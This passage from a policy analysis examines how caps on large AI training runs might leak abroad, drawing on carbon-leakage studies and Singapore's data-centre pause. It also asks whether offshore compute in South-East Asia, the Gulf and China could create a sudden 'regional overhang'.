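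Suppose without a cap, developers in one country would do 10 units of training in a year and developers elsewhere would do 5, where a unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. With the cap, the figures are 4 and 6.5. Training at home has fallen by 6 units and training abroad has risen by 1.5, so L is 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25. The world total has fallen by 4.5 units, which is 6 × (1 − 0.25). If L were 1, the cap would only have changed where training happens, and if L were above 1, the cap would have increased the world total.

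The estimated leakage rate depends heavily on the reference scenario. If developers abroad had performed only 3 units the year before, comparing the two years would show an increase of 3.5 units and give a leakage rate of 0.58. But 2 of those 3.5 units would have been added even without the limit. A growing industry abroad is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless someone can estimate how fast it would have grown otherwise.

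A cap can cause leakage even if no developer moves abroad. If capped developers buy fewer chips, their foreign rivals can get more of them sooner or at a lower price. Activity can also shift within the country. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models this kind of shift for carbon. When regulated firms burn less fossil fuel, its price changes and unregulated households burn more. Similarly, a cap on large training runs could free chips for many runs just below the threshold.

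### What happened with carbon

Climate economists have studied leakage for decades because a carbon tax in one country can send cement or steel production to another. The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that dirty industries settle where the rules are weakest.

Most estimates of carbon leakage are well below 100 per cent. Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found a typical range of 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. When the countries with a carbon price also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the range fell to between −5 and 15 per cent and the mean to 6. A negative rate means emissions abroad fell as well.

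Studies of what firms did after a policy took effect have often found even less. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* summarises research on individual firms under the European Union's emissions trading system, which requires companies to hold permits for the carbon they emit. The research found limited evidence of leakage or relocation, although some sectors were more exposed to losing investment. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) cites work by Naegele and Zaklan, who studied changes in trade and found no evidence that the system had caused leakage in manufacturing.

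These results may be too reassuring. Carbon prices were low for years, and European governments gave free permits to firms that faced foreign competition, as the OECD's *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024) points out. In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, OECD researchers used satellite data on cement and steel plants in 140 countries to estimate that each extra dollar on the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide cut a plant's emissions by 1.3 per cent. By their rough calculation, leakage through trade offset about 13 per cent of the domestic reductions.

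The type of climate policy also seems to matter. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Carbon taxes and trading systems increased the emissions embodied in imports, while technology support and non-market policies tended to reduce them. However, Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, consider the leakage rate significantly uncertain.

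A closer comparison to AI training is Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies several cases in which a ban raises emissions abroad by more than it cuts them at home, giving a leakage rate above 1. Emissions can rise even if the total amount of computing does not, because miners may move the same machines to a country with dirtier electricity. The result does show that computing can move abroad when its owners don't need local customers or suppliers.

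### Does the carbon evidence apply to AI?

Some of the conditions that kept most European manufacturers from moving abroad under the carbon market also apply to AI developers. An AI data centre, like a steelworks, is expensive and slow to build, and its owner won't abandon it over a modest extra cost. A developer faced with reporting duties that cost a few million dollars would probably comply and stay.

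A hard cap is different because a company cannot pay to exceed it. A steelmaker can keep its plant open and buy permits, but a developer that wants to train above the threshold has to give up the project or move it abroad. Shipping costs also protect local cement and steel producers, whereas a developer can quickly send a finished model home over a network. Both differences suggest higher leakage than the carbon studies found. Electricity is a better comparison than steel or cement, because production can shift to an existing power station in another country. According to the 2021 study of the European power system, uneven carbon prices displace generation in this way.

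The supply of chips makes it harder for developers to move abroad. Steelmakers avoiding a carbon tax can buy equipment from many countries, but nearly all the most powerful AI chips are subject to American export law. An American cap backed by control of those chips could therefore drive less activity abroad than a carbon tax would. A country without such control, such as France or Japan, would have no similar protection unless the United States helped.

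How much leakage weakens a cap on training also depends on the cap's purpose. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a climate policy with 14 per cent leakage keeps 86 per cent of its benefit. But if a training cap is meant to stop anyone from building a particularly dangerous model, a single successful run abroad could remove most of the benefit. Someone who only wants to slow the industry's average pace can tolerate much more leakage.

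### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore limited computing capacity by pausing new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and much of the growth took place across the border. The pause wasn't a cap on training, and most of the buildings were for ordinary cloud services.

Before the pause, Singapore added 768 megawatts of data centre capacity between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) reports that by 2021 the country had more than 70 data centres, totalling about 1,000 megawatts. The Edge Singapore reports that the pause held capacity at a higher figure, 1,400 megawatts. Part of the difference may come from sites that already had permission. The property firm JLL notes that several data centres opened in 2021 and 2022, although the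 government had approved no new construction since 2019.

Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green* says data centre capacity in Johor rose in four years from 10 megawatts in operation to between 1,600 and 2,000. But the later figure includes projects at an early stage of planning, so the comparison greatly exaggerates how much companies had built. The research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 megawatts in Johor that February on a similarly broad definition, most of it from the previous three years. Another research firm, BMI, has since estimated over 1,800 megawatts in Johor and 285 on Batam, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report*.

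The pause can explain Johor's growth only up to the amount of building it prevented in Singapore. The table gives estimates of that amount for two growth rates. The estimates allow for 60 megawatts of new capacity a year after 2022, the quota cited by a manager at the data-centre company Equinix in EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped*.

| Singapore's assumed growth without limits | Prevented in three years of pause | Prevented in the next two years | Total | Largest possible share of Johor's 1,500 megawatts |
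|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 megawatts a year, as before | 450 | 180 | 630 | 42 per cent |
| 300 megawatts a year | 900 | 480 | 1,380 | 92 per cent |

If demand in Singapore had kept growing at its old rate, most of Johor's expansion must have had other causes. If demand had doubled, the restrictions could explain nearly all of it. Both estimates of the restrictions' effect are upper limits, because some of the displaced projects went to Batam or other places, and companies may have dropped others. The Johor total also includes planned sites that may never open.

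Local sources disagree about how much Singapore's pause contributed to the Malaysian boom. The credit-rating agency Moody's said that Malaysia benefited directly from the pause, according to The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024). Borneo Bulletin and Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* also credit Johor's lower costs and favourable rules. Equinix's manager dates the start of the boom to the end of 2022, by which time Singapore had lifted the pause. That timing suggests that new demand and low costs mattered a lot, though Singapore's continuing quota makes it hard to separate their effects from those of the policy.

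Singapore had less reason than an AI regulator to worry about data centres moving abroad, because it wanted to limit electricity use within its borders and a data centre in Johor doesn't draw on Singapore's grid. The government later became more willing to expand capacity, and in May 2024 it planned to add at least 300 megawatts, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity*. Johor's sites did not close when the pause ended, so even a temporary limit can leave lasting capacity abroad.

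### What keeps developers where they are

| What holds a developer in place | Why it matters | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American law covers nearly all the best ones | Chips already abroad, or large supplies from other countries |
| Power and construction | A large new site takes years to connect and fill | Space in existing data centres, or a host that builds power stations for AI |
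| Capital | A gigawatt cluster costs tens of billions of dollars | Investment by a foreign government |
| Staff | Experienced engineers may not want to emigrate | Remote supervision, so that few have to |
| Headquarters | The home state can fine the company or its managers | A move, a spin-off or a new company abroad |
| Customers | Leaving a large market is expensive | Private use of the model, or enough sales elsewhere |

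Staffing limits a move abroad less than it seems to, because engineers can run a cluster from another continent. Construction is a constraint only if the developer needs new capacity. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 71,000 B200 chips 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power that many. A run just over the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need far less computing power. The 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indosat's Indonesian cluster could reach that threshold in 56 days, assuming they are B200s.

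Training at the frontier requires one of a few large clusters, and many of their owners depend on American suppliers. A lower cap is therefore easier to escape, at least for a developer whose project is only a little above it. The months of debate before a law takes effect would also give developers time to sign leases abroad.

Long waits for electricity at home already give American developers a reason to build abroad, and local opposition may add to the delay. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Crowell & Moring. If developers move abroad for electricity, officials may later mistake ordinary expansion for an attempt to escape a cap.

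### Which countries could take the work?

A frontier developer would gain little from moving to a country with few AI rules unless that country had chips and electricity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a classification in which "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training, "Compute South" countries have chips suitable for inference, and "Compute Desert" countries have neither. Only Compute North countries could host a large training run at short notice, and some of those countries may have strict rules.

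Counting AI chips by location can mislead, because the owner of a data centre may be subject to another country's law. US-headquartered cloud companies hold most of the world's AI chips, including some in foreign data centres. The US government could order those companies to enforce a cap on their customers abroad. Developers trying to avoid the cap would then be left with the much smaller pool of foreign-owned chips.

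Saudi Arabia has tried to attract foreign computing with a draft law on data embassies, which are data centres on one country's soil that operate under another country's law. The foreign country's training cap could still apply in a data embassy, but if that country had no cap, the developer might also escape stricter Saudi rules. The effect would depend on whose law applied to the work and whether Saudi inspectors could still enter. Either way, suppliers need American licences to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, so the draft law alone couldn't let developers move frontier training there to avoid a cap.

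Small amounts of unregulated computing can matter for other reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious users might seek out black-market chips in smaller countries to exploit differences in regulation. Developers can also avoid most of the cost of training by starting from someone else's published model. The legal and security site Lawfare reports that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The House bill's ban on fine-tuning would stop developers in the United States from doing this with the largest models, but not developers in Abu Dhabi.

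### Could the cap apply to training abroad?

The simplest way to discourage relocation is to apply the cap to every company headquartered in the country, wherever it trains. The Sanders–Casar bill could provide a basis for this because it would require developers of advanced AI to hold a federal charter. Congress would still need to say clearly that the pause covers work abroad, since American courts normally presume that a statute applies only within the United States.

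A company could try to avoid a cap by moving its headquarters or transferring the project to a new foreign firm. Legislators could make this harder by applying the cap to subsidiaries, controlling owners and individual citizens. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Congress has not passed, would bar US persons from advancing AI in China. If a cap used the same approach, an American engineer could not escape it by joining a company in Dubai. But it would not cover a foreign company that hired foreign engineers, so the approach would limit relocation much more than the growth of foreign rivals.

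A rule can reach those rivals if they want to sell in the country. The European Union's AI Act applies to some foreign developers on this basis. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes Recital 22 in the Act's preamble, which extends the law to companies in other countries if they intend people in the Union to use their systems' output, wherever the systems were trained. New York's RAISE Act is similar and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If the European Union adopted a training cap, it could enforce it by barring models that exceeded the limit from its market.

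A developer can still escape a market rule by keeping its model out of that market. Commercial developers have a strong reason to comply, because frontier models cost so much that their developers need customers in every large market. Lost sales would matter little to an army or an intelligence service. Enforcement can also come too late, since officials may first learn about a model when the company tries to sell it, long after the training they wanted to prevent.

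Chip controls act earlier, before a developer can equip a cluster abroad. The Data Center Moratorium Act would ban exports of US-origin AI chips to any country or company without laws comparable to its own. A developer could leave the United States, but would find it hard to equip a new cluster in a country without a similar moratorium. Congress would have to define "US-origin" carefully, because Taiwanese factories make most of the chips that American companies design. A separate Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026), would deal with American companies' own foreign sites. According to PolicyRisk, it would make it easier for trusted American firms to ship chips abroad, but would place limits on moving most of their computing capacity out of the country.

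An export ban cannot remove chips that are already abroad, and it could convince other governments that American technology is unreliable. Lawfare argues that sudden restrictions on access to American models give foreign users a reason to switch to Chinese and open alternatives. A chip ban could have the same effect, but not quickly, because Huawei still makes so few chips. The chips already abroad will also become less useful for frontier work as training runs grow. The ban would therefore be strongest during its first few years, provided that Washington was willing to accept large losses for American chipmakers and anger among its allies.

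### What an international agreement would need

If the main countries adopted the same cap, developers would have fewer places to go and each government would worry less about losing its industry. Heim and colleagues recommend common rules because both developers and cloud companies could otherwise move their work to places with lower standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if other countries joined, according to the findings of the Data Center Moratorium Act. These statements are easy to make while no such agreement exists, but they suggest that fear of rivals is a large part of the resistance to a cap.

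Governments would have to check each other's compliance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains why this is hard. Inspectors who come to count chips may learn other secrets, and current methods of monitoring how the chips are used are probably too intrusive for rival states to accept. Checking is hardest when trust is low and competition is intense, which is also when a cap would be most useful.

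The lower the cap, the more inspectors need to see. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a 90-day run the size of Grok 4 would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a government to notice the site and ask to visit it. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would need only about 1,400 B200s and 3 megawatts, which would fit in part of an ordinary data centre. An agreement that capped only the largest runs could therefore rely mainly on counting chips and inspecting large sites. An agreement with a threshold as low as the House bill's would also need access to cloud companies' records and much more trust between members.

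President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wants no part of international AI regulation, Scripps News reports. An agreement without the United States would lack the largest group of developers and the strongest control over chips. If the United States did join, the agreement might not need to include every country, because members could refuse to supply chips to those that stayed out. China would be the main exception, because it has its own chipmakers and several leading developers. If it rejected the cap, Chinese companies could still train at home on whatever chips they could obtain.

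## Does computing power built offshore create a regional overhang?

Offshore building has probably created only a small regional overhang so far. An overhang here means computing power that could go into frontier training before the government that set the limit could react, and most of the offshore chips were already in use. The American rule of November 2026 could temporarily enlarge the overhang by leaving some of those chips without customers.

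### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a hardware overhang goes back at least to 2010. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine the argument that cheap computers as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explains that the outcome depends on whether hardware or software holds AI back. If hardware does, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so they can't run many copies. If software does, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so once they find them, they can run many copies at once, and progress may be very sudden.

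For example, suppose hardware becomes good enough ten years before the software does, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years in between. By the time the software is ready, a budget that could once have run one copy would run 32.

Later writers use the term in different ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* stays close to the original meaning, while LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies the term to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

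*Taboo “compute overhang”* says the term has no agreed definition and suggests one: an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This definition is the closest to the regional version, in which the software already exists and developers lack only permission or access. A comment under the post adds that the relevant measure is how much hardware a laboratory could use if it wanted to, rather than the world's supply. For example, if 20 tenants divide a million chips among themselves, none of them has a million-chip cluster.

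### Three tests

A regional overhang depends on whose limit is in question, since a cluster in Abu Dhabi may be beyond a British regulator's control but not an American one's. Compute is part of an overhang if it meets three conditions:

1. The chips are idle, or their operators could quickly switch them to frontier training.
2. The chips are outside the control of the government that set the limit.
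3. The switch would happen faster than that government could respond.

The size of the possible jump is a ratio:

jump = compute a developer could use for frontier training before the response ÷ compute it uses for that now

A developer that trains on 20,000 of its 100,000 chips and serves users with the rest could increase its training compute up to fivefold by moving the rest to training. If it already trains on all 100,000, there is no overhang, however large the cluster is.

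Switching can be quick if the chips already have fast enough connections between them. Preparing the data may take weeks, as it did for the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia, but a developer can do that work at home, where a foreign regulator is unlikely to notice. The regulator might detect only the training run, which may last about 90 days.

The American response to Chinese renting took longer than that. Stanciuc reported that BIS was mapping the rentals within weeks of Kimi K3's release in July 2026. The remote access rule took effect about four months after the release, and existing hosts then had 90 days to obtain licences. A tenant could have completed one 90-day run before the rule took effect and another before the licensing deadline. The next response could be faster because the rule now exists, but BIS would still have to find the cluster and persuade or force the host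 to cut off the tenant.

### How large could the jump be?

If 24 per cent of China's compute is rented abroad, the Institute for Progress's estimate for the end of 2026, losing all of it would leave 76 per cent. Regaining it would multiply the remaining compute by 1 ÷ 0.76, or 1.32. To express this as time, suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Then

months of growth = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 5,

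where s is the rented share and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is about two months. If the rented share is 31 per cent, the Institute's estimate for the end of 2027, the factor is 1.45 and the result is nearly three months. Slower growth makes the same jump worth more time. At threefold growth a year, the 24 per cent share would be worth three months.

National totals understate the effect if rented chips do most of the training. The table applies the same formula to larger shares.

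| Share of training compute that is rented | Factor gained by regaining it | Months of growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 per cent | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 31 per cent | 1.45 | 2.8 |
| 33 per cent | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 5.2 |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 10.3 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 17.2 |

A third is ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of the compute that China can use for frontier training. For Alibaba and ByteDance, the share may be more than half, if the Carnegie Endowment is right that they trained their best models mainly in South-East Asia. For DeepSeek, which trains in China, it may be close to zero. The larger figures also assume that a company can't replace lost training chips with ones it uses for other work. It could probably switch some of those chips to training, though Chinese-made chips are usually in smaller clusters.

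Losing rented compute would set China back by more than two months because its stock of compute grows more slowly than frontier training runs do. The Institute's figures, as ServerNews reports them, imply that China's compute without rentals would grow from 3.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 6 million at the end of 2027. At that pace, Chinese firms would need five to six months to get back to 4.6 million if they lost their million rented H100-equivalents.

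ChinaTalk's model gives a comparable result by another method. It estimates how much the remote access rule delays Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. The article's title gives a total delay of six months, which at that rate would require the rule to block somewhat more than half of the rented compute.

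All these calculations depend on uncertain totals. ChinaTalk was confident only that its April chip count was right to within an order of magnitude.

### What does the gap between models show?

A country can be further behind in computing power than in the quality of its AI models. China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. At fivefold growth a year, computing power takes almost 21 months to grow by a factor of 16, so China's lag in models is about a third of its lag in computing power.

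Much of the explanation is that Chinese developers can follow American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American laboratories have already proved. The article estimates that without drafting they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It also notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a developer that loses a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

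If the one-third ratio held for small changes, two months of compute growth would correspond to about three weeks of model progress, and ten months to a little over three months. The conversion is crude because the factor of 16 is a comparison of two countries rather than of their largest training runs.

Other measures of the gap give different results. Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" by March 2026, when the leading American model was 2.7 per cent ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small lead in scores can take months to close if scores rise slowly. By November, the research firm Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But the firm had recently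 changed its method, so the new tests may explain part of the apparent widening.

None of these measures can show whether anyone has spare chips. A small gap may come from plentiful compute or from following the leading developers closely. If Chinese models suddenly caught up after a limit failed, an overhang could explain it, but so could a new training method or a well-timed release.

Tom's Hardware also cites a more direct clue, a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If that is true, Zhipu was using the chips it lost rather than holding them in reserve. However, this is a second-hand report about only one company.

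### The case for an overhang

South-East Asian companies have built data centres for Chinese tenants, and many of these companies now need a licence to serve them. According to Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, an S&P analyst equates the licensing rule's threshold of 12 million TPP with about 1 megawatt of contracted power. He expects the rule to affect most data centres in the region, and he expects some operators to need new customers. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. In the United States, by contrast, data centres that companies build for their own use make up 48 per cent of working capacity.

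A former project manager told The Straits Times that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, because they expected to profit even if they paid penalties for not using it.

An empty data center hall has no computing power, but it could speed up a later expansion, because a developer who obtained chips could skip much of the construction. Chips are hard to get for now because Nvidia told partners in the region that shipments were temporarily suspended, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

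Electricity figures are a poor guide to how many chips are present. Malaysia's trade minister put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. If B200s used all of that power, at 2 kilowatts each, they would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, more than the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Most of the power must be for future growth or other kinds of computing.

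Uninstalled chips are closer to an overhang, because an operator with a finished data hall could start using them within weeks. The UAE received chips before its new campus was ready, and companies in South-East Asia may also hold uninstalled chips, but no public count exists.

There is some evidence that chips already running have unsold capacity. Ronit Jain, who runs a company building an exchange for computing capacity, told Bloomberg that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers had "excess capacity" and were trying to sell it to American buyers. On his company's index, the rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

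That is a fall of 7 per cent, but prices had started to decline in October, before the rule appeared, and were still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. The small fall suggests that some owners are short of customers. It can't show how many chips are idle, but the high price makes a large glut unlikely. Jain also stands to gain if owners trade their spare capacity.

Chips that serve users are probably a much larger potential source of computing power for training than idle ones. If one tenant could switch half of the 700,000 H100-equivalents added in Johor and on Batam in 2026 to a single 90-day training run at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training. This is an optimistic upper limit, because the chips are at several sites and no one knows whether a single tenant controls that many.

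A host government could also take over the data centres on its territory. Foreign operators would struggle to resist, and chips already installed would keep working without American permission. The government would still need spare parts, software and people able to train a large model.

### The case against an overhang

Switching chips that are already in use to training is expensive. A company that moves 10,000 B300s from serving customers to training for 90 days gives up about $155 million in rental value at the late November price, and may also lose the customers. This cost will stop most companies from switching at short notice, but a government or a developer that thinks a breakthrough is close might accept it.

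Leakage also reduces the sudden jump in compute that would follow if a limit collapsed. Suppose Chinese firms have 100 units of compute and a limit would remove 24 of them without leakage. If half of that loss returns through other hosts, the firms have 88 units. If the limit later collapsed, their compute would rise by a factor of 1.14 instead of 1.32, equal to about one month of frontier growth instead of two. But the jump is smaller only because the firms lost less compute. A government that uses a strict limit to slow them more therefore risks a larger jump later.

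Moving chips from one country to another does not add to the world's supply. If Nvidia sends 100,000 chips to Johor instead of Texas, the world can still do the same amount of training. The main exception is when electricity is scarcer than chips, because a site in Malaysia may then use chips that would otherwise have waited years for an American grid connection. But that increases the compute in use, while an overhang requires compute that is not yet training frontier models.

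Who holds compute can change without creating a regional overhang. If Washington had approved the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for South-East Asia, Chinese firms would have held a larger share of the world's compute from then on, even if every chip had been in use from its first day. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Chip sales would reduce that advantage, and a government may have good reason to oppose them, but the harm would not come from a sudden switch. The neoclouds now looking for American customers are causing a shift in the other direction, since the chips stay in Asia while the users change.

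The United States also keeps some control over hardware abroad. It can stop new shipments and blacklist a host, and Nvidia now requires would-be cloud partners in South-East Asia to use its chip-tracking system, Downing reports. These measures work best on a host that plans to expand and less well on a tenant or government that needs the existing chips for just one run, because tracking can't switch a chip off and a shipment ban affects only the next cluster. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, partly because President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive.

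### South-East Asia, the Gulf and China

The table applies the three tests to each region, taking the United States as the government that sets the limit.

| Region | Idle or quickly convertible? | Outside American control? | Faster than the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | Some unsold capacity and probably many serving chips | Only partly, while hosts want American chips | Yes before November 2026, uncertain now |
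| The Gulf | Very little until the new clusters open | Partly, on chips that local companies own | Possibly, if a host government acts |
| China | Some, but much of it scattered or hard to use | Yes, for chips already there | Yes |

South-East Asia has the most rented compute, but its governments have shown little interest in defying Washington. Malaysia's investment ministry had data centres told not to serve Megaspeed and the six related companies on the American blacklist. The trade minister said that operators unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. He also told Parliament that data centres will have to pay for the electricity they reserve even if they don't use it, which makes it more expensive to keep halls empty in the hope that Chinese tenants return.

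Willing hosts can still be slow to act if they don't know who uses the machines. The official in charge of investment in Johor was unsure how much capacity companies there leased to firms that the United States had barred. A tenant could therefore finish a training run before anyone identified it, though at greater legal risk than before November.

In the Gulf, the answer depends on clusters that companies are still building. Once the first part of Stargate UAE opens, the UAE government could claim it for a very large training run. American law doesn't currently forbid an Emirati frontier model, so the cluster would create an overhang only under a future cap on training.

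China has chips that the United States can't withdraw, including smuggled ones. Some of China's compute is probably underused. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises Chinese industrial policy for allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently. ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* argues that poorer western provinces built data centres after misjudging demand.

The Chinese government is trying to make such capacity easier to use. At the end of 2025 China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power, and a national platform could schedule 110,000 petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. If both figures refer to 16-bit operations on AI chips, the platform could assign about 7 per cent of the total, or the equivalent of roughly 111,000 H100s. That many H100s could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation,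 about two thirds of Grok 4's training compute. But the platform monitors 1,129 separate facilities, so it probably could not use all that capacity for one conventional training run. Some of the chips it can schedule may also already be in use.

Prices suggest that the best chips are scarce in China. A B300 rack that sold for $2.8 million there costs about $600,000 internationally, Downing reports. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such a premium if they could easily use a large stock of similar chips. Downing puts China's 2026 supply of domestic AI chips at up to 3.5 million and demand at far more than 5 million. Older chips may still be idle in remote provinces, since they are poor substitutes for a B300.

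Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many accounts of China's AI strength mistake resources for useful capabilities, and this warning applies to official totals of computing power. China also can't quickly make enough chips to end its shortage. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In the short term, a sudden rise in Chinese frontier training would have to come mainly from existing chips, either by combining underused ones in China or by regaining access to clusters abroad.
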